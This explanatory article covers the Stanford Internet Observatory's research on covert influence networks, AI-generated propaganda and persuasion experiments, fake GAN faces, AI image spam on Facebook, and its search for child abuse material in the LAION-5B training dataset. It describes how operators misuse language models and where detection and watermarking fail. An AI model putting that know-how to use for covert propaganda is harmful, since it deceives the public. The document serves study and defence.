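# The Stanford Internet Observatory: research on online abuse and generative AI, and its closure

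## What the observatory was and how it investigated influence operations

The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) was a small research group at Stanford University that studied how people abuse online services. It opened in 2019 and wound down in 2024. Its staff investigated covert propaganda, rumours about elections and vaccines, child sexual abuse material and, from the early 2020s, generative AI. The wider field, which practitioners call trust and safety, covers finding, preventing and responding to such abuse.

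Alex Stamos, who founded the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), came to Stanford from Facebook, where he was chief security officer when Russian operatives used the platform to interfere in the 2016 US election. SIO did not yet exist in 2016, so some accounts are wrong to credit it with exposing that activity that year. SIO was part of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which opened in June 2019 under Nathaniel Persily and Dan Boneh, according to the center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021).

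The founding money came largely from Craig Newmark, who started the classified-advertising site craigslist. His foundation gave $5 million to recruit nearly a dozen people, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019). The Hewlett Foundation's *Stanford University* (2022) records a later grant of $350,000 for twelve months, partly for SIO's role in the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that tracked rumours about voting.

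Renée DiResta, who studied how propaganda spreads through social networks, was the first research manager. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who works on deception and online harm, was faculty director. David Thiel was the chief technologist. Shelby Grossman, a political scientist, worked on the propaganda investigations, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer, worked on encryption and the law of online abuse.

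### From takedown to report

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion, in the cases covered here usually through accounts that hide who runs them. Between 2019 and 2024, SIO published more than 70 analyses of such operations and of platforms' action against them, according to DiResta's September 2026 essay, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. DiResta helped run the work and is not a neutral judge of its value, but the essay clearly describes how the work was divided.

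A typical case began when investigators at Twitter or Facebook found a network of accounts that broke the rules against fake or coordinated activity, and the company removed it. Sometimes the investigators started from a tip. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of six networks Twitter disclosed in October 2022, one was investigated after a tip from another company and another after government partners flagged it, while the security firm Mandiant had already written about a third network. After removing a network, the company gave outside researchers a takedown dataset, which contained the network's posts and account records.

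SIO's analysts first checked who each account claimed to be and whether its photograph belonged to someone else. Next they looked for coordination, such as identical captions posted minutes apart or posts at mechanically regular times. They counted hashtags, key terms and linked websites to establish what the network was arguing for, and they examined followers and replies to see who, if anyone, it was reaching. Then they looked for traces outside the platform. A username might turn up again on Telegram or Reddit, and domain registrations or archived pages might connect a supposedly independent news site to its earlier owners. Searching elsewhere was their main advantage over a platform's own staff, who see mainly what happens on their own service.

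Attribution, or working out who was behind the network, came last and was the hardest part. Platforms could see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and hidden connections among accounts, but SIO could not. It could look for public evidence that agreed or disagreed with a platform's conclusion, but it could not repeat the platform's analysis. Technical signals do not settle attribution even for the platforms. A skilled operator can fake a location, as DiResta and colleagues warned, and a genuine location in China or Iran does not show that the government there gave the orders.

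Two reports from 2019 set the pattern for the observatory's investigations. In the first, DiResta and Grossman described how officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, invented journalists and think tanks to place articles in small outlets, while the GRU's own Facebook pages attracted little interest. The second examined Facebook pages aimed at several African countries, including Libya, Sudan and Madagascar. Facebook had traced the pages to people connected with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Wagner mercenary company.

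### Unheard Voice

Most research on influence operations dealt with Russia, China and Iran. *Unheard Voice*, published in August 2022 by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that maps online communities, instead examined accounts that promoted the interests of the United States and its allies in Central Asia and the Middle East. The two organisations believed this was the most extensive case of covert pro-Western activity on social media that open-source researchers had yet analysed.

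The material came from two removals that summer. Twitter supplied 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts, dating from March 2012 to February 2022. These figures exclude another 24 accounts that Twitter added the day before publication. Meta supplied 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts had belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an overt US government messaging programme, so the analysts first set the overt accounts aside. They then sorted the covert ones into four campaigns by audience.

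| Campaign | Twitter accounts | Facebook profiles, pages and groups | Instagram accounts | Main language and themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 12 | 25 | 10 | Russian; praise for US aid, Russia and China as threats |
| Iran | 21 | 7 | 6 | Persian; corruption, women's rights, the cost of foreign wars |
| Afghanistan | 6 | 1 | 1 | Pashto; against Iran, the Taliban and Islamic State |
| Middle East | 30 | 15 | 6 | Arabic; against Iranian influence in Iraq, the Houthis and Russia |

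The methods were familiar from Russian and Chinese operations. Ten of the Central Asian accounts and pages posed as news outlets. One of them, Intergazeta, copied articles from the BBC's Russian service with small changes, and another posted a word-for-word Russian translation of a bulletin from the US embassy in Tajikistan. In the Iranian campaign, Dariche News described itself as independent of any organisation, but it reposted many of its articles from Persian-language media funded by the US government. Several personas had faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an early kind of AI image generator. GAN faces always have their eyes at the same point in the image, so an analyst can lay a suspect portrait over known GAN faces and see whether the eyes line up.

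Posting times also helped expose the accounts. Those in the Afghan, Central Asian and Middle Eastern campaigns posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which suggests scheduling software. Much of the content concerned real abuses, but some was inflammatory and unverified, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees were coming back from Iran with organs missing. Four accounts in the Iranian campaign promoted hardline views in Iranian politics, and the researchers could not work out why.

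Few people responded to the posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Two Facebook videos did draw hundreds of thousands of views, one about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and the other about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This is some evidence against the idea that secrecy increased influence, though a known institution may attract followers for other reasons.

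Twitter listed the covert accounts' presumptive countries of origin as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta listed the United States, but neither company named the organisation behind them at the time or shared its technical evidence. The best public clue to who ran them was a Twitter account called Discoverer (in Arabic). In 2022 it presented itself as a servant of Iraqis and Arabs and used a face that was probably GAN-generated. Archived copies from before May 2021 showed a different picture, a location in Florida and a statement that the account belonged to US Central Command, the US military headquarters for the region. A Facebook page in the covert set had the same name and face.

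Graphika and SIO still did not blame the Pentagon. They said that the origin of the covert campaigns was unclear and that they could not assess how the overt and covert accounts were related without technical indicators. They were right, given their evidence, because a shared name and picture can link personas without showing who ran four campaigns. That November, Meta, which had the login data, reported links to people associated with the US military. DiResta now writes that SIO investigated operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which is a firmer description than the 2022 report alone could support.

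### Effort and impact

DiResta's rule for reading any of these cases is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." The six networks that Twitter disclosed on 26 October 2022 show why the rule is needed and why impact is hard to measure. Twitter had found technical links to China for three of them and to Iran for the other three. SIO and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the US midterm elections. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (83.9%) had no likes.

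The totals behind this percentage appear to include retweets. Likes for a retweet normally go to the original author, so some of the zeros don't indicate how many people read the tweets. One account in a pro-Trump network posted more than 300 retweets a day. The totals also include 310,043 tweets (44%) from a single pro-China network of 1,872 accounts that said little about the midterms, so the whole total should not be treated as a failed attempt to influence the election.

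Attention was also spread very unevenly. One Iran-linked network of 16 accounts got 1,359,772 likes on 24,579 tweets, an average of about 55 each. It had joined a circle of left-leaning users who agreed to follow anyone who followed them, which gave the network an audience. Its most successful persona had 24,319 followers, and one of that persona's tweets, about the Ukrainian president refusing asylum, got 29,120 likes.

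Engagement counts can also understate an account's reach. 10Votes81, an account in another Iran-linked network, posed as a progressive campaign group. It had 2,244 followers, and its best tweet got 612 engagements. Yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, a Washington television station quoted it, and real advocacy groups listed its logo among their partners. The same operators appear to have run a busy Reddit account that helped moderate a political forum. DiResta and colleagues concluded that the six networks had achieved no significant engagement overall and that real Americans dominated the conversations they tried to enter. That conclusion is fair for the networks as a whole, but it covers only attention, because nobody measured whether any reader changed their mind.

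### What outsiders can check now

Researchers could do this arithmetic only because Twitter had given them the tweets. Their access to platform data had never been secure. In July 2019 Stamos told Reuters that pressure on Facebook to protect privacy was making misuse harder to see (*Craigslist founder, Facebook's ex-security chief team up over 2020 online fears*, The Jakarta Post, 2019). After 2022 access shrank quickly. Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after the release of the six datasets. The old arrangement survived for a few days, and Musk even retweeted a post promoting SIO's analysis. According to DiResta, within months congressional investigators and writers working from Twitter's internal files had recast contact between platforms, researchers and government as a censorship scheme, and companies backed away from such contact.

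The observatory also lost tools it had used in its investigations. Twitter, soon renamed X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had supplied the follower histories of the Central Asian pages in *Unheard Voice*. By early 2024, DiResta writes, X had largely left the industry's system for sharing information about influence networks, and SIO found that accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

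An announcement by X in August 2026 shows what remains after the observatory's closure. The company said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. Their posts covered electricity prices and strain on the grid, and included cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026) noted that X published some sample posts but no list of accounts, and did not say what the rest of the farm was posting. X said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, but Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, found it unclear what action the company would take against these accounts, so "takedown" may be too strong a word. Walker also noted that Musk's AI businesses depend on data centres, which is a good reason to want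 an independent check.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University was able to check some of the accounts. He searched Clemson's own archive of data from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. For the accounts he found, the August announcement probably described suspensions that were months old. Linvill called the episode a "non-story". His detective work was good, but it depended on a private archive and on a hashtag that happened to be visible, and it left more than 199,000 accounts unexamined.

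In *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign*, published in June 2026, OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users asked in Chinese for posts in which they would pose as Americans. Engadget recognised illustrations from that report among X's samples. According to DiResta, OpenAI traced the operators to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients and found no sign that the material had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's tracing, much as they had to trust Twitter's in 2022, although in 2022 they had the complete set of posts.

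Some outside research continues without help from the platform. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) described a network on X whose accounts claimed to be Australian, American or Filipino and posted AI-generated political commentary. They judged a Chinese origin very likely from the coordination of the messages and the structure of the text. Researchers can still find a network this way, but they have no dataset of removed accounts to show how much of it they have found.

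SIO also did work for the field that did not depend on takedown data. It launched the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, a free peer-reviewed journal, in 2021, held an annual research conference, and ran a consortium for teaching materials. Its own teaching began in autumn 2019 with Trust & Safety Engineering, a Stanford computer science course. In a 2024 statement, SIO said that the journal, conference and consortium would continue under Hancock, but warned that its founding grants would soon run out. It is uncertain whether all three still run in 2026, since SIO made that promise two years earlier.

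## Research on AI-generated propaganda, fake faces and spam

In September 2020, three months after OpenAI opened its text generator GPT-3 to a limited group of users, DiResta predicted in The Atlantic that such tools would make propaganda cheap to produce and hard to trace. Her essay, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, begins with "Alice Donovan", a freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence. Donovan pitched stories to CounterPunch, a left-leaning site, for 18 months, and its editors accepted a handful. The editors later found that she had copied from other writers, including one who was also invented.

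DiResta argued that such mistakes happen because writing is laborious. People who have to produce a lot of text copy it, and investigators can search for the copies. A text generator produces new wording each time, so DiResta expected it to remove that clue. She also expected it to let operators far less capable than the Russian government run large campaigns, until the sources were "untraceable" and the supply "essentially infinite". She had little evidence beyond the passages that GPT-3 wrote for the essay. SIO's later work tested parts of her forecast.

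### The 2023 report

In October 2021 SIO, OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a two-day workshop for 30 specialists in AI and disinformation. In January 2023 Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published the resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which sorted the changes they expected under three headings that disinformation researchers already used: actors, behaviour and content. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, so it was partly assessing its own product.

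"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Many of those firms also do honest marketing, which makes it hard for an AI company to turn them away. The paper also expected propagandists to post more, test messages more cheaply on one platform before using them on another, and use chatbots to argue with people one to one. Those who knew little of their target's language or culture would write more convincingly, and propagandists would no longer need to paste the same text everywhere. The paper expressed high confidence that propagandists would find language models useful, but much less confidence about how they would use them.

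Their cost argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose a propagandist pays a wage of *w* per hour, and a worker can either write *h* posts an hour or review *r* machine-written ones. The model charges *c* per post, and a fraction *p* of its posts are usable. Then *n* human posts cost *nw/h*. To get *n* usable posts from the model, the propagandist must generate and review *n/p* of them, at a cost of (*n/p*)(*c* + *w/r*). If *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper whenever

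*r/h* > 1/*p*.

If one in five of the model's posts is usable, the model saves money as long as a worker can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is fairly easy. But this covers only the cost of writing. A campaign also needs accounts that stay online and people who read them, and the networks that Twitter disclosed in 2022 were already producing far more text than their audiences responded to.

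Goldstein and colleagues then identified four points at which someone could interrupt a campaign. The earliest is the design of the model. A developer might train it on subtly altered data so that its output carries a detectable trace. Researchers at Meta had done this with images, but a short post has little room for a hidden pattern, and a propagandist could switch to an unmarked model. The next point is access to the model. A company can restrict who uses its model and for what, but this fails if competitors are less strict or if a freely downloadable model is good enough.

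At the dissemination stage, AI companies could store what their models write and help platforms match it to suspicious posts. This matching would miss encrypted channels, and a small edit to the text would defeat an exact match. At the last stage, belief, media literacy campaigns might make readers more careful, but might also make them distrust accurate reporting. The authors did not endorse any particular measure and thought that any effective response would need to combine several.

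### Can a model write persuasive propaganda?

SIO had meanwhile run an experiment to test whether AI-generated propaganda persuades people. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. Each article made a claim that the team could state in one sentence, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Several claims were false or debatable.

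For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style and length. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts only if they were too long or too short.

In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults. Respondents first rated the claims on four of the topics without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control. They then read an article on each of the other two topics, either original or machine-written, and rated those claims.

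| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 did slightly worse than the human propagandists. The researchers also tested two kinds of help. In one, a person read the output and dropped the two articles that did not make the intended claim. In the other, the researchers imitated a fluent English speaker by correcting the example articles and stating the claim plainly in the prompt. With either kind of help, the difference between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda was not statistically significant.

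Luck probably inflated the 52.7% figure, because the researchers chose the "best" article on each topic by how many respondents it had persuaded. A propagandist would have to test the articles first to make the same choice.

The comparison may also be biased towards GPT-3, because the researchers gave it the exact point they later asked respondents about, whereas some of the original articles made several points. They saw this problem and also compared the articles on credibility and writing style, where GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals. The originals did not set a high standard, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy.

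A single reading in a survey can't show how propaganda works in ordinary life. The respondents read articles that most people would never come across, and answered straight away. The researchers didn't check whether respondents still agreed a week later, or after hearing the other side. They argued that their estimates might be too low, since a real campaign could show someone many articles and later models would write better ones. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test whether the effect of repeated articles would outweigh forgetting and rebuttal.

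They were right, at least about the quality of the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from a range of experiments that AI-generated content influences beliefs at least as effectively as non-expert humans do, and that larger models are more persuasive. Much of the newer research tests persuasion through conversation, the tactic that the 2023 report predicted would emerge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues compared models spanning more than four orders of magnitude in scale, and tested eight ways of prompting them to persuade. The most effective prompt, which told the model to rely on information, increased persuasion by 2.26 percentage points over a plain instruction.

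*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did not find the same overall advantage for the information prompt, which slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4 but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. The paper's two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, run in August 2025, conversations with four of the models raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points over a control group, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. The researchers adapted the advertisement estimate from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked the video in their own.

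AI has therefore improved relative to human propagandists since GPT-3, which only roughly matched them. But the comparison is uneven because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the chatbot's advantage may come from time and attention rather than better arguments. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions immediately afterwards, as the GPT-3 team had. And a covert operator would first have to get a stranger to start talking to a chatbot, whereas a survey company pays people to do so.

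### Fake salespeople and Facebook spam

These experiments dealt with politics, but SIO's two main field studies of generated images found people trying to make money. The first study began in December 2021, when DiResta received a sales pitch on LinkedIn from Keenan Ramsey, who claimed to work for RingCentral, a communications company. In her profile photo, Ramsey wore only one earring, her hair blurred into the background and her eyes were exactly in the middle, as they are in GAN portraits. A few days later a real RingCentral employee followed up on the message. A journalist then contacted the employers and the university listed on Ramsey's profile, and none had a record of her.

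In *This salesperson does not exist*, Goldstein and DiResta (2022) documented 1,003 LinkedIn profiles with apparently AI-generated faces. They found the profiles by following LinkedIn's suggestions of similar profiles and by searching for firms that advertised AI-generated avatars. The profiles listed at least 63 current employers. A commercial detector rated 968 of the 975 pictures it examined as more than 90% likely to be GAN images, although the researchers could not audit the detector. NPR (2022) found that many of the profiles were meant to generate sales. Some seem to have been used for several clients in turn, much as a propaganda firm might reuse its personas.

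The researchers stopped at 1,003 profiles because they thought they had proved their point, so the count is not an estimate of how common such profiles were. A later study of Twitter, *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), found 7,723 generated faces among 14,989,385 profile pictures, or 0.052%, counting only those its detector could recognise. Many of the accounts were new and had few followers, and a significant portion were created in bulk.

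In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 71,000 followers, and together the images drew hundreds of millions of engagements and exposures. A picture of a kitchen had 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Another image, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", showed Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs and received 209,000 engagements. Some commenters warned others that the pictures were fake, but many congratulated nonexistent children on cakes and paintings they had supposedly made.

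Facebook's recommendations probably helped AI-generated images spread. According to Meta, posts from pages that users did not follow rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspected that the ranking system promoted AI images because people reacted to them, and their own Feeds began filling with such images after they clicked on a few. But they could not inspect the ranking system, and the 24% includes all recommended posts, not only AI images.

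The spam pages mostly sent visitors to websites full of advertising, with the link in the first comment. The scam pages offered products that did not exist or tried to collect personal details. Some operators had stolen their pages. One page had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. After its name changed in December 2023, it began posting AI images and gained some 300,000 followers within a week, which the researchers considered suspicious. Other pages posted AI images without any clear sign of manipulation. Nobody interviewed the operators, so their motives are partly guesswork.

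Spammers tend to adopt new technology early because they can profit before platforms react. These studies fit that pattern. The Facebook pages drew much more attention than most of the political networks SIO had examined. The studies cannot show what share of all misuse was commercial, since one began with a sales message and the other examined pages chosen because they posted AI images in bulk.

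### AI in recent influence operations

There is now direct evidence that text generators increased the output of at least one propaganda site, as had been forecast. In 2025, researchers at Clemson University compared articles from DC Weekly, a state-backed site, from before and after its operators adopted AI tools. *Generative propaganda* reports that the tools helped the operators publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

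The reach of propaganda campaigns has been less predictable. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website published copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. Despite this elaborate setup, the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

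That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that apparently did better. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) noted that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported that it considered high-impact. Both used tactics similar to those CounterPunch had encountered. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

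AI did only part of the work in the Russian case. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they also hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these employees, rather than a chatbot, seem to have written much of what the centre published. OpenAI assigned the ratings itself, and a planted article is evidence that the operation reached people, but not that it changed their minds.

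DiResta's prediction that AI would make propaganda untraceable has held up less well so far. Some operators are still careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined one AI-driven campaign and found repeated text and fragments of the prompts in its articles. It concluded that the operators had most likely used models from the Llama 3 family, which Meta lets anyone download. However, investigators can study only the campaigns they catch. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic detectors spot heavy-handed AI persuasion more easily than human-written persuasion, but do worse when the AI text is subtle.

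A propagandist who uses a commercial chatbot also leaves records with the company that runs it. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped OpenAI connect them to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The published articles alone would not have contained this evidence. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid leaving such records, a weakness in access controls that the 2023 report had identified.

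## Child abuse imagery and the LAION-5B finding

SIO's researchers checked every picture they collected from social media for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even when they were studying propaganda, as David Thiel described in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The checks kept illegal images off Stanford's computers, and the tool used for them later made a separate line of research possible.

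The tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that uses perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that changes only slightly when someone resizes the picture. The service compares the fingerprint of a new image, *h(x)*, with that of a known one, *h(k)*, and reports a match if the distance between them is below a threshold *t*:

*d*(*h(x)*, *h(k)*) ≤ *t*.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Either kind of hash lets a computer recognise a known image without anyone looking at it, but a new image has no stored hash to match.

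In 2023 SIO used these methods on two social networks. For *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*, Thiel, DiResta and Stamos traced connections among Instagram accounts and found 405 that appeared to advertise sexual material made by minors themselves. For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, Thiel and DiResta examined about 325,000 posts over two days on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. PhotoDNA matched 112 of them to known CSAM. Mastodon has no central company to scan uploads, so the volunteers who run each server have to arrange their own checks.

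### The report with Thorn

SIO and Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety technology, published SIO's first study of generated abuse imagery in June 2023. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) reported that hobbyists had made openly available image generators much better at producing realistic adult content, and that offenders were using the same advances to produce CSAM. They expected generated images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

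In early 2023, photorealistic computer-generated images still made up less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums the researchers analysed, according to the summary in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The figure covers only those forums.

The Thorn report covered real children as well as invented ones. An offender can use a generator to make new images of a child who has already been abused. Moderators and police may spend time trying to identify a child who does not exist, and someone caught with real photographs can claim that they are fake. The report discussed several defences and their weaknesses, including removing known CSAM from training data and adding watermarks that are hard to strip out.

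At this stage, child-safety researchers assumed that the models were combining what they had learned from adult pornography with what they had learned from ordinary pictures of children. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) described this as the only explanation researchers had considered until then. The assumption was reasonable because image generators routinely combine things that never appeared together in their training data, and although people had reported suspicious entries in training datasets, nobody had verified that any were CSAM.

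### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.85 billion images on the public web, compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. Each entry contains a link to the image, the caption from the original web page, the image's dimensions and predicted scores, including one for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. LAION took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used an AI model to discard pairs in which the caption did not seem to fit the image. The index does not contain the images themselves, so developers who want to train a model on them have to download them from the links.

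Other researchers had already warned about this kind of dataset. Abeba Birhane and colleagues had found pornography and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller dataset, and later audited LAION's data for hateful content in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). Google's developers also found pornographic images and racist slurs in LAION-400M, and decided not to release the image generator they had trained partly on it. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to remove illegal material but there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

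These warnings had not established whether the dataset contained CSAM, partly because the law made it hard to check. In the United States it is a federal crime to search for, view or possess such material, with no general exception for researchers. Thiel's team therefore needed a method in which Stanford never handled the images and only an organisation with legal permission could view them.

The work began in September 2023, after AI researcher Alex Champandard told SIO about a suspicious caption. PhotoDNA found no matches in the first sample, but the tip led Thiel to design a systematic search. He reported it that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

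Thiel started with the entries that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit, because PhotoDNA was too slow to check billions of images. SIO sent the links to PhotoDNA, whose servers fetched the images and compared them with known CSAM. SIO then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff can lawfully view suspected CSAM. They confirmed or rejected each match and noted cases where they could not judge a person's age.

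Thiel then used the confirmed matches to find images that the classifier had ranked lower. LAION-5B came with an embedding of each image, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Thiel looked for the entries nearest to each confirmed match and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. C3P had to check the matches first because a false match would have led the search to the wrong images.

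MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one part of the dataset, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, about 4.5%, to known CSAM. The 88 matches represented 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

SIO ran two other checks to cover gaps in this method. It used a classifier built by Thorn to look for abuse images not yet on any list, and sent the strongest results to C3P. It also compared cryptographic hashes of known images, supplied by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), with the hashes in LAION's metadata. SIO reported the links it found to NCMEC and C3P so they could get the images taken down.

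### How much was there?

The search produced 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts verified 1,008. News reports sometimes give only one of these figures, which explains much of the variation between them. *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023), published in The Verge the day the report came out, gives a figure that matches neither, "at least 1,679". David may have used an advance copy or a count from a different stage of checking. Stanford's repository lists several later revisions of the report but gives only their dates. The figures 3,226 and 1,008 are safer to use because it is clear what each one counts.

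| Count | What it covers | Share of 5.85 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,008 | Items verified by outside experts | 0.000017% |
| 3,226 | All suspected items | 0.000055% |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION later matched to lists of known material | 0.000038% |

The verified share is about one entry in 5.8 million. This is a lower bound, because SIO examined only about 32 million entries, roughly 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Multiplying the count by 200 to estimate the total would be wrong, because Thiel deliberately started with the entries most likely to be illegal.

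About 30% of the links SIO checked were dead. If dead links had been as likely as live ones to lead to CSAM, there would have been about 1,440 items (the 1,008 verified ÷ 0.7) when all the links worked. The true figure was probably higher, since hosts have more reason to remove abuse images than other pictures. Lists of known CSAM are also incomplete, and classifiers miss some images. Thiel told Hendrix that the real total might be 30% to 50% larger, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what SIO had found.

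LAION (2024) disagreed in its account of cleaning the dataset. It matched the whole index against more than 16 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, and against further hashes from Thiel. The lists overlapped, and together they identified 2,236 links. LAION called this a strict upper bound and said the figure refuted claims of many thousands of links.

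LAION's check is good evidence against very large estimates of *known* material. But LAION used cryptographic hashes, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known image, and it could not find images that were not on any list. LAION also subtracted Stanford's 1,008 links from its total of 2,236 and suggested that the remaining 1,228 or so were probably dead. That does not follow, because Stanford had checked only a small part of the dataset and could have missed links that still worked.

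### What the images did to the models

In its announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, SIO said that models such as Stable Diffusion were "trained directly on CSAM". The evidence makes this likely for some early models but does not prove it for any particular one. Developers usually trained on part of LAION-5B, and they could download only the images that were still online. Thiel said that the first Stable Diffusion models used a broad section of the dataset, including entries scored as explicit, where most of the CSAM was.

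Even if a model learned from these images, they may not be what enabled it to produce CSAM. Thiel wrote that the images did not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity and children, but that they probably had some influence. Repeated images were more worrying, because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data, and that could mean reproducing the likeness of a real victim.

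Showing that the abuse images gave a model the ability to produce CSAM would require training the same model with and without them, which no one could lawfully do with real CSAM. Cretu and seven colleagues (2025) used a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses, to test whether removing children from the training data would protect a model. Their detectors missed some children, and the remaining images were enough to make the protection weak. If removing most pictures of children has so little effect, removing a few thousand abuse images is unlikely to take away a model's ability to produce CSAM. There is still a strong reason to remove them, because every copy of the dataset that came with its images contained photographs of real crimes.

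### Withdrawal and replies

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before SIO published. LAION (2023) replied that it distributed only links, that it had filtered the data before release, and that it was already working with the IWF. Thiel agreed that the developers had tried, but thought their filters were poor. They had relied on an AI model and a set of keywords, some badly chosen, when a child-safety organisation could have helped them screen out all the known images from the start.

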